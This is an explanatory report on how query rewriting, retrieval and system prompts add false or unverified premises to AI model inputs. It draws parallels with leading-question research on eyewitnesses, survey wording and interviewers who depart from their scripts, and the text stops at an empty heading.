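# False and unverified premises that automatic rewriting, retrieval and system prompts add to AI model inputs

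## How a request changes before a model reads it

An injected premise is a claim that the user did not state and that a processing step added to an AI model's input. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot seldom send a user's words alone to a language model. Other software may first rewrite the request, search the web with a version of it, paste in the results and place standing instructions in front. Engineers call this software the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), likens the harness to an automatic prompt engineer because it builds the prompt, the text that the model receives.

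Most of this added text is useful, and some of it is necessary. For example, a model cannot recommend a restaurant "near me" without knowing where the user is. But users usually have not checked the added text and often cannot see it. If it is wrong, the model may give a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

### One request, step by step

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* uses the example query "What are some good restaurants near me?", which doesn't specify a city or a kind of food.

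The first change often comes from a prompt rewriter, a model that rewrites a user's request before another model answers it. ChatGPT does its own rewriting when it searches. It may estimate from the user's IP address that they are in the San Francisco area, and then search for "top restaurants San Francisco". With memory on, it can also use facts saved from earlier conversations. OpenAI gives the example query "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" for a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in the city.

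The query then goes to an outside search provider. OpenAI may send the user's general location with it, but withholds the IP address and account details. Copilot Chat similarly sends Bing what Microsoft calls "a few words generated from the prompt", without user identifiers. The search provider therefore receives the rewritten query, while the user mainly sees an answer with links to sources. Developers who build on OpenAI's research models can also see the search queries in the output. *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide to those models, suggests that developers may want to show these queries to their users.

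Retrieval augmentation then adds search results or stored documents to the model's input. This makes up for the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end (January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*). Van Duijn and colleagues describe a typical retrieval system in seven stages. The system cuts documents into chunks and indexes them, turns the question into search queries, collects candidate passages, reorders them by relevance, and bundles the best with their sources and dates. The model then writes an answer from the bundle, and the system shows the sources and logs the process. The sample code in their book fetches 200 candidates and keeps eight by default. Eight passages about restaurants can easily contain dozens of claims about chefs, prices and opening hours, and any outdated claims enter the model's input with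 the rest.

In a workplace, the added passages may come from private files. In a step Microsoft calls grounding, Copilot adds text from documents the user has permission to open, then sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Copilot Chat also stores the prompt and the response so that the customer's auditors can look them up.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see, comes before the conversation and can contain many factual claims. Anthropic's prompt for its Claude apps lists the company's current models and products. It also includes a note that users can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier message that gives a different knowledge cutoff may be accurate. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, but not those for Claude Code or Claude Cowork.

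All of this reaches the answering model, which produces the answer from the processed input. In some products, that model never receives the user's own wording. In ChatGPT's deep research feature, an intermediate model expands the request and passes on the expanded version. Sample rewriting instructions in OpenAI's *Deep research* guide call for the first person, "from the perspective of the user", and forbid inventing details. If the intermediate model invents one anyway, the answering model reads it as something the user said.

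Larger systems add another handover, in which an orchestrator model splits a task and writes instructions that an executor model carries out in a separate context. In the set-up used in *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), the executor starts with only the orchestrator's instructions, which sometimes specify the wrong kind of work.

### Premises and presuppositions

A premise is a claim that a question or instruction takes for granted. The query "Top restaurants San Francisco" rests on the premise that the user wants to eat in San Francisco, although it doesn't say so. When a premise comes from the wording itself, linguists call it a presupposition. For example, "He stopped smoking" presupposes that he smoked.

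The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence. "He stopped smoking" implies that he used to smoke and that he no longer does, while "He did not stop smoking" still implies only that he used to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a similar definition, in which sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true whenever either A or its negation is true. Many ordinary words and constructions trigger presuppositions, including "know", "before" and definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago".

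Presuppositions also tend to survive in questions, in "if" clauses and after "maybe". Requests to AI models are often questions, and "Has he stopped smoking?" presupposes that he smoked, just as the statement does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises testing for presuppositions with several constructions, because negation alone can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. A speaker can also cancel a presupposition, as in "He did not stop smoking, because he never smoked."

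Listeners rarely object to a presupposition and tend to adjust their beliefs to fit it, which linguists call accommodation. They do this more readily when the presupposition is plausible. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who mentions having to take their dog to the vet. A stranger will accept without a thought that the speaker has a dog, but would accept a penguin less readily. The paper also cites behavioural experiments in which people processed presupposed content faster and more shallowly than asserted content. Listeners may therefore scrutinise a false claim less when it is presupposed.

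A premise added by a system prompt tends to be an explicit claim, while one added by rewriting a question is more likely to be implied by the wording.

### Correct, unsupported and false additions

Some injected premises are correct. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Because these events happened after Claude Opus 5's training cutoff, the model's system prompt, quoted in Willison (2026), describes them and states that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Without the notice, the model might well deny that the suspension happened.

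An unsupported addition is a guess with no evidence behind it, though it may happen to be true. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeFair*, built a query rewriter for short-video search in the Chinese app WeChat, which handles over 100 million such queries a day. In one example, a user types "crepe cake". The user's recent searches are for videos of people eating cake, and the older history includes recipe tutorials. A rewriter that turned this into "dairy-free crepe cake recipe" would be guessing, since nothing in the history suggests a dairy restriction.

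OpenAI warns that a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another place, can affect the location it infers. If the user in the restaurant example is in Chicago but connects through a VPN in San Francisco, the query "top restaurants San Francisco" rests on a false premise, even though the system had evidence for it. Support is much easier to measure than truth, because a researcher can compare the rewritten text with the context that the rewriter had. Checking truth requires knowledge of the world or of the user.

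### Leading without being false

A leading question is worded to favour one answer, whether or not its premise is false. Psychologists have tested such questions on witnesses, and text added to a request can steer a search engine or a model in a similar way. The word "vegan" in the restaurant query may be accurate and still spoil the results for a user choosing a steakhouse for a friend's birthday. OpenAI gives another example, in which a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Neither "immunotherapy" nor "2025" need be an error, but the year favours pages from 2025, so the same search in 2026 would push the latest news down the list.

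"How to make crepe cake" is a purer case of what Ren and colleagues call intent drift, a change in what is being asked between the original request and the rewritten one. The user did once look at recipes, so the rewrite has support, but today the user wants to watch people eat. Ren and colleagues count drift separately from unsupported additions, and drift was more common for every rewriting model in their offline comparison. Drift rates ran from about 4 to 16 percent, and rates of unsupported additions from under 1 to about 7 percent. A check that looks only for invented details would miss the more common problem, at least in this kind of search, where the rewriter has a long personal history to draw on.

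Leaving a request unchanged can also fail the user. In the cake example, the bare query "crepe cake" adds nothing, but it doesn't get the user the eating videos either, and Ren and colleagues score it as a failure. Of the 19,696 queries in their test set, 12,528 needed a rewrite and the other 7,168 were better left as they were. Those proportions reflect how the team filtered its data and are a poor guide to search in general, but software can clearly make both kinds of mistake. When a request leaves out a necessary detail, the system can ask the user for it, as ChatGPT's deep research does before it starts, though this adds an exchange. Otherwise it has to guess the detail or tell the answering model to treat it as open, which works for a preferred cuisine but not for a city.

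### Three rates to measure

How much harm such guesses do depends on three things, which multiply:

P(error through an injected premise) = P(added) × P(false | added) × P(relied on | added and false)

The addition rate, P(added), is how often a processing step adds a premise. The error rate, P(false | added), is how often an added premise is false (the vertical bar means "given"). The reliance rate, P(relied on | added and false), is how often the answering model acts on a false premise instead of ignoring or correcting it. Suppose software adds a premise to half of all requests, a tenth of those premises are false, and the model relies on 60 percent of the false ones. Then 3 percent of requests go wrong in this way. The risk rises when a system adds several premises to each request. If it adds five, each with an independent 3 percent chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one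 error is about 14 percent.

The formula leaves out intent drift and other true but leading additions because they contain nothing false. It also does not count the answers that correct additions improve, so a system with a high addition rate is not necessarily bad.

Most studies measure only one of the three rates. Ren and colleagues report how often rewriters add unsupported details, which is a partial addition rate, but not whether the details are true or what a model would do with them. Stojanovska and colleagues measured two rates, how often orchestrators add details and how often those details are right. Sieker and colleagues measured only reliance. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each falsely presupposing that a politician had been active at a rival party's conference, and put every question three times to three models from 2024. GPT-4o went along with the falsehood in 10 percent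 of its responses, Llama 3 8B in 50 percent and Mistral 7B in 92 percent.

Multiplying rates from different studies is risky because the reliance rate depends on the kind of falsehood. GPT-4o accepted invented activities at a party conference 18 percent of the time when they were plausible, such as giving a speech, but 2 percent of the time when they were unlikely, such as karaoke. When rewriters use a person's location and history, the falsehoods they add will mostly be plausible. A reliance rate measured on outlandish premises is therefore probably too low for the premises these rewriters add.

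## Leading questions put to witnesses and survey respondents

People also answer questions containing premises they did not supply, and psychologists and pollsters have found three effects that are easy to confuse. A question's wording can change a person's immediate answer. A false premise in a question can later appear in what the person reports remembering. A question about something unfamiliar, or even non-existent, can lead people to make up an opinion on the spot.

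### Answers that change with the wording

A question can shift answers without containing anything false. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus describes interviews with 40 people who thought they were helping with market research on headache remedies. She asked some of them whether they got headaches "frequently" and, if so, how often, and they reported an average of 2.2 a week. Those who heard "occasionally" instead reported an average of 0.7 a week.

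Presuppositions can have a similar effect. Loftus cites an experiment in which Harris asked people to guess either how tall or how short a basketball player was. "How short" presupposes that the player is short. People asked that question guessed 69 inches on average, against 79 for "how tall". They had little other information, so it was reasonable to treat the wording as a clue.

The wording of a question affects what witnesses report, even though they saw the event themselves. In a study published in 1975, Loftus and Zanni showed 100 students a short film of a crash involving several cars and then gave them 22 questions. Six of the questions, three about things in the film and three about things that weren't in it, came in two versions. Half the students read versions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" The other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?", which presupposes that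 there was one. Students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing the item, whether or not it had been in the film.

A poll about the Holocaust produced a much more public error. In November 1992 the Roper Organization asked 992 American adults, on behalf of the American Jewish Committee, whether it seemed possible or impossible that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened. People had to work through a double negative and answer "impossible" to affirm that it happened. Twenty-two percent chose "possible", and another 12 percent did not know. After the results came out in April 1993, the 22 percent figure appeared in articles such as the Los Angeles Times' *Holocaust Denial Seen Gaining Ground* (1993).

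According to the news agency JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994), Roper's staff introduced the double negative when they reworded the committee's version of the question, trying not to encourage people to answer yes. Both organisations approved the new version, so the question was flawed before any interviewer could also change its wording. Roper's analysts missed the problem too, because the answers looked consistent with those to the survey's other 16 questions.

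In January 1994 Gallup tested the wording by giving Roper's question to half of a new sample and a plainer one to the other half. With Roper's wording, 33 percent said it was possible that the Holocaust had not happened. When Gallup asked "Do you doubt the Holocaust actually happened or not?", 9 percent said they did. Roper repeated its survey in March 1994, asking people whether it seemed possible that the extermination never happened or whether they felt certain that it did. Only 1.1 percent chose "possible" and 91 percent were certain, as JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994) reported.

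Gallup's test is the better evidence that the wording was to blame, because both halves of its sample answered at the same time. Between Roper's two surveys, publicity about new Holocaust museums and the film *Schindler's List* may have changed what people knew. However, when pollsters used Roper's question in Britain, France and Germany, only 5 to 8 percent of people gave the "possible" answer, and the committee's director cited those figures to defend the wording. The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* reports that the American public waited 14 months for a proper correction.

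The committee wanted to know how many Americans doubted the Holocaust, but Roper's rewritten question partly measured how many could understand a double negative. The question assumed nothing untrue, so its fault was closer to intent drift than to a false premise.

### The barn that was not in the film

Loftus tested whether a premise in one question could affect the answer to another question much later. She showed 150 students a video of a car accident and gave them ten questions about it. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", although the video showed no barn. The other half got the same question without the mention of a barn.

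A week later, without seeing the tape again, all the students answered the question "Did you see a barn?" Of the 75 students who had read about the barn, 13 (17.3 percent) said yes, compared with two (2.7 percent) of the 75 others. Most students did not report the barn, but a single phrase in a question about speed had made this error about six times as common.

To test whether the word "barn" had merely sounded familiar after a week, Loftus showed another 150 people a film, shot from inside a car, that ends with the car hitting a baby carriage pushed by a man. One group answered questions that presupposed things missing from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another group answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A control group answered only unrelated questions. A week later, all three groups answered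 the direct questions. The table gives the percentage who then said yes.

| Item missing from the film | Control group | Direct question earlier | False presupposition earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the start | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Centre line on the road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

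Presupposing an object therefore led to more false reports than mentioning it. The difference between the direct-question group and the control group was not statistically significant. Loftus and Banaji later wrote in *Memory Modification and the Role of the Media* that merely asking about a barn was enough to make false reports more likely, which is a stronger claim than the original data support.

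A false premise can also distort an answer without appearing in it. Loftus showed 40 students a film in which eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then asked them about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the students who had read "four" remembered 6.40 demonstrators on average, and those who had read "twelve" remembered 8.85. Only a tenth of each group answered with the number in the question, and the difference remained when those students were excluded. Checking the answers only for the false number would have missed most of the effect.

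A true premise in a question also makes people more likely to report seeing what it mentions. After a film in which a car ran a stop sign, 53 percent of students reported seeing the sign when an earlier question had mentioned it, compared with 35 percent when it had not.

### When the questioner has an interest

In Loftus's experiments, the questions came from no one in particular. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints*, objected that this is an odd way to use language, because listeners usually know who is speaking and can guess why. They suggested that a false presupposition might enter memory only when it has no apparent source.

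They tested the idea on 106 university students, who watched slides of a staged collision and then answered 13 questions. For two of the three groups, four questions contained false presuppositions. One concerned "the bushes on the southeast corner", which might have blocked the view of the driver who caused the crash. The slides showed a pole and a stop sign on that corner, but no bushes. One of these two groups also read that the driver's lawyer had prepared the questions. The control group got neutral versions, with "anything" in place of "the bushes".

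Two days later, the students who had read the false presuppositions without a named source reported seeing an average of 0.94 of the four missing items, compared with 0.54 in the group that knew about the lawyer and 0.43 in the control group. Naming an interested party therefore removed about four-fifths of the effect.

A lawyer has a client to protect and no first-hand knowledge of the crash. Dodd and Bradshaw's second experiment used a source who had been there. They gave 111 high-school students a written account of the same accident, attributed to either a bystander or the driver at fault. Both versions contained the same three false details, including an oily road that might excuse the driver's skid. Students who read the bystander's version later reported an average of 1.11 of these details, against 0.78 for the driver's version and 0.58 for a control version without them. Attributing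 the account to the driver thus reduced the effect by about three-fifths. In both experiments, the difference between the suspect source (the lawyer or the driver) and the control was not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 40 students, so these sources may well have had some influence.

The students were also primed to be suspicious, because the lawyer's questionnaire included the instruction "Consider the source of these questions", which people rarely hear outside a laboratory. Loftus and Banaji report that warnings about possible misinformation help people resist it, as does reading slowly. In one study that used slides of a purse snatching, people who resisted the false details in a later text had spent an average of 10.1 seconds on each sentence, compared with 7.6 seconds for more suggestible readers.

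### Changed memories or changed reports?

The barn experiment measured what people said, and someone might say yes for several reasons. The question may have altered the original memory, or the original may survive alongside the newer information but be harder to recall. McCloskey and Zaragoza argued for a third possibility, that misleading questions change what people report without changing the memory. For example, a student who remembers nothing about the roadside might reason that the experimenter mentioned a barn, so there was probably one.

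Loftus and Banaji reply that the effect on what people say about their past is beyond dispute, whatever happens to the underlying memory. They think it is probably fruitless to ask whether the original memory survives intact. Their reply fairly defends the practical finding, since a court hears only the witness's report, but it does not establish that the memory itself changed.

Mentioning a lawyer might simply have made students more cautious, a response bias that would make them say yes less often to every question. Dodd and Bradshaw checked this with six questions about things that were in the slides. The control group said yes to 3.00 of them on average and the lawyer group to 2.91, so mentioning the lawyer had not made students deny things indiscriminately. They could still have been wary of only the items the lawyer had mentioned, which would be sensible but would not require any change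 in memory.

Loftus and Banaji answer another possible objection, that students watching a short film have nothing at stake, with a demonstration in a train station. A woman left her bag on a bench, and while she was away a man reached into it and pretended to hide something under his coat. She came back crying that her tape recorder was missing. A week later, a student posing as an insurance agent telephoned the witnesses and asked whether they had seen the recorder. About half said they had, and some described its colour, although there had never been a recorder. The scene was lifelike, but the demonstration had no comparison group, and the witnesses could reasonably infer that the man had taken something.

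Yuille and Cutshall put leading questions to witnesses of a real, emotional crime in Vancouver, and their findings challenged the laboratory work, according to InThinking's teaching summary, *Yuille & Cutshall (1986)*. The percentages from the film experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often real witnesses make mistakes. They are better evidence that a presupposition can mislead people and that its source matters.

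### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Survey respondents sometimes give opinions about laws that don't exist. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The question presupposed that the act existed, but the researchers had invented it. Even so, 33 percent of people took a side, according to Smith's (1981) review of this research, *Nonattitudes*. Bishop later asked about an invented "1995 Social Security Reform Act", and 22 to 25 percent gave an opinion, according to Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*.

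Few of these people confused the invented law with a real one. Smith concludes that many instead guess what a law does from its name and then answer from their general outlook. His example comes from Schuman and Presser, who asked a national sample about two real but very obscure laws and got opinions from 26 to 31 percent. One was the Monetary Control Act. Many respondents seem to have assumed that the act was meant to curb inflation, and supported it because they supported curbing inflation. The law actually dealt with bank regulation, so the respondents had supplied a false premise that the question did not contain.

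British evidence also suggests that people don't just pick answers at random. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on an invented issue. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give one, though this effect was weaker. Interest may encourage people to work out a meaning, while knowledge may help them notice that the issue is invented.

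Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, attribute people's answers about made-up issues largely to pressure from how interviewers ask the question and handle "don't know". When interviewers offered a "no opinion" option before asking, the share who took a side fell from about a third to about a tenth, so most people who would otherwise have made up an opinion were willing to admit they had none.

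YouGov repeated Bishop's question in Britain, and 18 percent of respondents gave an opinion. It also told some people that Conservative politicians wanted repeal, and others that Labour politicians did. In *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones gives the results for Labour voters. With no party mentioned, 12 percent supported repeal and 11 percent opposed it. When told that Conservatives wanted repeal, 10 percent supported it and 24 percent opposed it. When told that Labour wanted repeal, 19 percent supported it and 4 percent opposed it. These subgroups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

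Distrust of the source did not help these voters notice the false premise. When repeal was presented as a Conservative proposal, the share of Labour voters with an opinion rose from 23 to 34 percent, and everyone who opposed repeal still accepted that the act existed. Dodd and Bradshaw's students, by contrast, had seen the accident and could compare a suspect claim with what they remembered. Knowing who made a claim may do little to help someone who has no other information about it.

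### Which effects could occur in a language model

Replacing "a broken headlight" with "the broken headlight" in a question can change a language model's answer, as it can a witness's, because the model computes its output from the text it receives. Sieker and colleagues used questions about German politicians to test for this kind of reliance on a false presupposition.

A model could also produce the equivalent of a made-up opinion. Even without social pressure, a model asked about an invented law might infer the law's purpose from its name, because names are often good clues in its training data. Training that rewards a confident answer more than "I don't know" could have a similar result. An instruction that explicitly allows the model to question the premise might work like a survey's "no opinion" option.

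The experiments on sources are harder to apply to AI models. When a prompt rewriter adds a claim to a request, the answering model may receive it without any label, much as Loftus's students read about the barn. A label would at least let the model discount the claim, but whether models defer to a claim's source has to be tested separately.

The lasting memory change that leading questions can cause in witnesses may have no counterpart in AI models, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay fixed while it answers questions. A false premise can still affect later answers in the same conversation, because the earlier text usually remains part of the input. It can last longer if the product saves facts between conversations. For example, if software wrongly records that a user is vegan, the error may affect a restaurant search months later. But a stored note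 is much easier to correct than a witness's memory. The user can delete it, and if the software has kept a log, the note can be checked against the original request.

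## Interviewers who change the wording of questions

In a telephone survey, people answer the question they hear, which may differ from the one the survey's designers wrote. The interviewer may read the script word for word, but may also shorten a question, explain a term, suggest an answer, or enter an answer without asking the question. The interviewer's role is like that of a prompt rewriter, with the designers as the user and the respondent as the answering model. Survey organisations have the original script and often record the calls, so researchers can compare the two and count the changes.

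### Scoring recorded interviews

Researchers do this by behaviour coding, in which trained coders go through recordings or transcripts and label what the interviewer and respondent do at each question. Cannell, Fowler and Marquis devised the first scheme in 1968, with twelve codes. A year later Marquis and Cannell, working from tape recordings, used 47. Ongena and Dijkstra compared 48 schemes in *Methods of Behavior Coding of Survey Interviews* and found 134 categories for interviewers' behaviour alone, though most schemes include a code for how faithfully the interviewer reads the question.

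The US Department of Agriculture has applied the method to its Agricultural Labor Survey. Interviewers telephone farms and ask how many workers each farm had in a particular week, what kind of work they did, their hours and their pay, then ask the same about a week three months earlier. Ridolfo, Biagas and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior Coding of the April 2018 Agricultural Labor Survey*, coded 41 of these calls, 22 with the original script and 19 with a revised one. The table shows their five codes and, as an example, the percentage of times each applied to the original script's question about total hours.

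| Code | What the interviewer did | Week in April | Week in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading | Read the question with at most slight changes | 40 | 0 |
| Verified response | Checked an answer the respondent had already given | 8 | 24 |
| Failure to verify | Entered an answer based on earlier replies without checking it | 0 | 44 |
| Major change | Changed the meaning of the question | 48 | 12 |
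| Shortcutting | Entered an answer without asking and without enough earlier information | 4 | 21 |

Interviewers who fail to verify and interviewers who shortcut both put unchecked claims into the data, but only those who fail to verify have evidence for their claims. When a prompt rewriter fills in a city from a user's earlier conversations, that is the equivalent of failure to verify, and when it makes up a city, that is the equivalent of shortcutting.

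When interviewers change, skip or fail to verify a question at least 15 percent of the time, survey researchers take that as a sign that the question is faulty. They also measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.77 for the April calls. The codes record departures from the script, but an interviewer who skips a question may still enter the right answer. In the terms used for AI systems, behaviour coding is closer to measuring an addition rate than an error rate.

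### What interviewers told farmers

None of the interviewers using the revised script read its opening question as worded. That question listed which workers to count, and interviewers usually left the list out. They made major changes to the question about gross wages for the April week 70 percent of the time with the original script and 63 percent with the revised one. The survey needed the total paid to a group of workers, but interviewers asked questions like "And what was their pay?" and often assumed that everyone earned the same.

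Some interviewers put an answer into the question. One asked for the largest number of workers on any one day in 2017 and added "Was it all 9?" Another asked "And you don't pay overtime?" Farmers corrected some of these suggestions and let others pass. Other interviewers gave false definitions. H-2A is a US government programme that brings in foreign farm workers temporarily, but one interviewer explained the term as "migrant workers or any contract work". Ridolfo and colleagues found that interviewers' misunderstandings led them to count some workers wrongly and leave out others, which could affect the wage rates that the department publishes.

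Unchecked assumptions were most common in the second round of questions, when interviewers already had a set of answers to copy. The question "Would they still be under that same classification?" presupposes that the same people worked in both weeks. In one call, the interviewer asked whether the farm had workers in January "too" without giving the dates, and the farmer said that the same two were supposed to be working. When the interviewer mentioned January 7 to 13, the farmer realised that only one of them had been there. The interviewer needed eight exchanges to get an answer, and a more hurried one would have recorded two workers.

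Before the October 2018 survey, the department redesigned the problem questions and trained interviewers to read them exactly. It also added an introduction warning farmers that some questions might seem repetitive but the interviewer had to ask them as worded. Rodhouse, Ridolfo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior Coding of October 2018 Agricultural Labor Survey*, compared 1,622 coded items from April with 2,060 from October. The share of questions read exactly rose from about 12 to 53 percent, and the share that interviewers skipped or answered themselves without checking fell from 49 to 12 percent.

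Major changes fell much less, from 29 to 23 percent, so interviewers were still altering the meaning of almost a quarter of the questions. They read 81 percent of questions about the peak number of workers exactly as written, but only 23 percent of those about base wages. The new training, script and introduction began at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instruction to follow the script.

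Farmers also gave more usable answers. In April, 34 percent of questions got an answer that met the question's intent in the first exchange, compared with 61 percent in October. Most of the improvement came from interviewers asking questions they would previously have skipped. Excluding skipped questions, the figures are about 67 percent for April and 70 percent for October.

### Did the changes cause errors?

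When Rodhouse and other researchers at the department analysed the April data, they found that answers were more likely to contain measurement errors when interviewers had departed from the script. This was a correlation, and interviewers may have improvised more on farms with complicated workforces, where errors were likely anyway. Departing from the script may still help, since the questionnaire was long and repetitive, and interviewers with long experience of farmers told the department that conversation worked better.

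Editors reviewed the data after the calls, but they corrected only 9 percent of the wrong answers and made about 7 percent of the accurate answers less accurate. At those rates, editing improves more answers than it worsens only if more than about 44 percent were originally wrong. The editors had the recorded answer but apparently little evidence of how the interviewer had obtained it. Anyone who checks an AI model's answer without seeing the rewritten prompt is in the same position.

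The April calls were unusually bad. Rodhouse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which interviewers read between 30 and 96 percent of questions exactly as worded. In the studies Ongena and Dijkstra reviewed, interviewers made major changes to between 0 and 25 percent of questions. These ranges are too wide for any single figure to represent interviewers in general.

Interviewers can read a question accurately and still add something afterwards. Bell, Fahmy and Gordon (2014), in *Quantitative conversations*, studied 23 recorded interviews from a British poverty survey. Of 1,635 questions, interviewers read 55 percent exactly and 37 percent with slight changes that didn't affect the meaning. They made major changes to 7 percent and skipped fewer than 2 percent. But 48 percent of their follow-up questions suggested a particular answer, and 21 percent of their explanations misrepresented the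 question's meaning. All the interviewers were experienced and had agreed to be recorded, so they may have been more careful than interviewers usually are.

The way a question is written can make interviewers more likely to change it. *The effect of question characteristics on question reading behaviors in telephone surveys* (Olson, Smyth and Kirchner, 2020) found that interviewers in two national telephone surveys in the United States were less likely to read long questions exactly and fluently. Difficult language and remarks in parentheses also made exact reading less likely.

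### Fixed wording or fixed meaning

Survey researchers disagree about whether interviewers should always keep to the scripted wording. In strictly standardised interviewing, which Fowler and Mangione set out in 1990, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written. If a respondent is confused, the interviewer repeats the question or asks them to answer it as they understand it. Everyone hears the same words, and the interviewer has little chance to influence the answer.

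The objection to standardised wording is that the same words can mean different things to different people. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, give the example of a babysitter who works for several families and doesn't know whether that counts as more than one job. Under the US government's definition, it is one job. A strictly standardised interviewer must leave the babysitter to decide, and some babysitters will decide wrongly. Conrad and Schober describe an alternative, conversational interviewing, in which the interviewer explains the definition in whatever words are needed. The explanation adds a correct premise to the question.

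*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) tested the two methods in a laboratory. Respondents answered telephone questions about fictional situations, so the researchers knew the right answers. In straightforward cases, almost everyone answered correctly with either method. In complicated cases, conversational interviewing produced much more accurate answers, but the interviews took more than three times as long.

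A later experiment by Schober, Conrad and Fricker varied how much freedom interviewers had. In one of its complicated cases, respondents had a receipt for a floor lamp and had to say whether they had bought household furniture. Conrad and Schober, in their 2005 review *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, give these results for the complicated cases:

| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers (%) |
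|---|---|
| Give no explanation | 28 |
| Read out the official definition if asked | 59 |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55 |
| Offer the official definition without being asked | 66 |
| Offer an explanation in their own words without being asked | 87 |

Waiting for respondents to ask was not enough, because many did not realise they had misunderstood. Even when interviewers could explain freely, respondents asked for help in only 47 percent of the complicated cases.

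To test whether this mattered outside the laboratory, Conrad and Schober had 227 people answer the same ten questions about their housing and purchases twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always standardised. People changed 22 percent of their answers when the second was conversational, compared with 11 percent when it was standardised again. The purchases they listed in the conversational interviews also fitted the official definitions better.

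The review estimates that real respondents' circumstances were complicated about 11 percent of the time. If the laboratory results carried over, letting interviewers explain questions freely would raise accuracy by 59 percentage points in those cases, or by about 6.5 points across all answers. That is a modest gain for much longer interviews, but it would benefit the people whom the standard wording served worst.

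Two differences may explain why these results seem to contradict the farm survey, where departures from the script were associated with more errors. In many of those departures, the interviewer skipped a question instead of explaining it. Many of the farm interviewers also did not understand the terms they were explaining, whereas those in the experiment had official definitions to work from, and their own explanations were accurate 93 percent of the time.

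Letting interviewers reword questions helps when they know what the designers meant. A prompt rewriter usually has less information about the intended meaning, because there is no official definition of what a particular user had in mind.

### Many interviewers or one model

Advocates of fixed wording also worry about interviewer variance, the extra uncertainty that arises because interviewers influence answers in different ways. If one interviewer tends to suggest low wages and another high wages, the survey's average depends partly on who made the calls. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

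deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews each interviewer conducts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer. The formula gives the ratio of the variance of the survey's average to what it would be if all answers were independent. The second term is there because each answer is correlated with the m − 1 others from the same interviewer.

Even a tiny correlation reduces precision when each interviewer questions many people. If m is 50 and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. A survey of 1,000 people by 20 interviewers is then only as precise as one of about 671 people without interviewer effects. Those effects make its margin of error 22 percent wider.

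In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (2018), West, Conrad and colleagues tested conversational interviewing in a national face-to-face survey. The quality of answers improved, and ρ seldom rose by much, although giving interviewers more freedom might be expected to increase it.

The formula can also be applied to one AI model that rewrites everyone's questions, although this is an inference that these studies did not test. A single model removes the differences between interviewers but gives every user the same bias, like one interviewer who conducts the whole survey. With 1,000 interviews, m becomes 1,000 and the design effect rises to 10.99, assuming the model's habits affect answers as much as those of a typical interviewer in the example. The survey would then be about as precise as one with 91 independent answers.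 Adding more people would hardly improve precision, because their questions would all have the same slant.

Such a bias would also be hard to notice. Researchers can compare the results of different interviewers, but with a single model they would have to give some people the original wording or use a second model, much as Gallup exposed the faulty Holocaust question by splitting its sample. But a developer who finds the bias can correct it for everyone at once, whereas the Department of Agriculture had to retrain interviewers at several call centres, and some centres still followed the script much more closely than others.

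However, the same model can word its questions differently each time. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewer wrote a new opening question for each participant on each of ten fixed topics. The researchers compared the questions using cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning on which identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.61 between questions on the same topic and 0.34 between questions on different topics. The effects of random differences in wording would tend to cancel out over many participants, but the effects of consistently assuming a particular kind of answer would not.

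### AI interviewers

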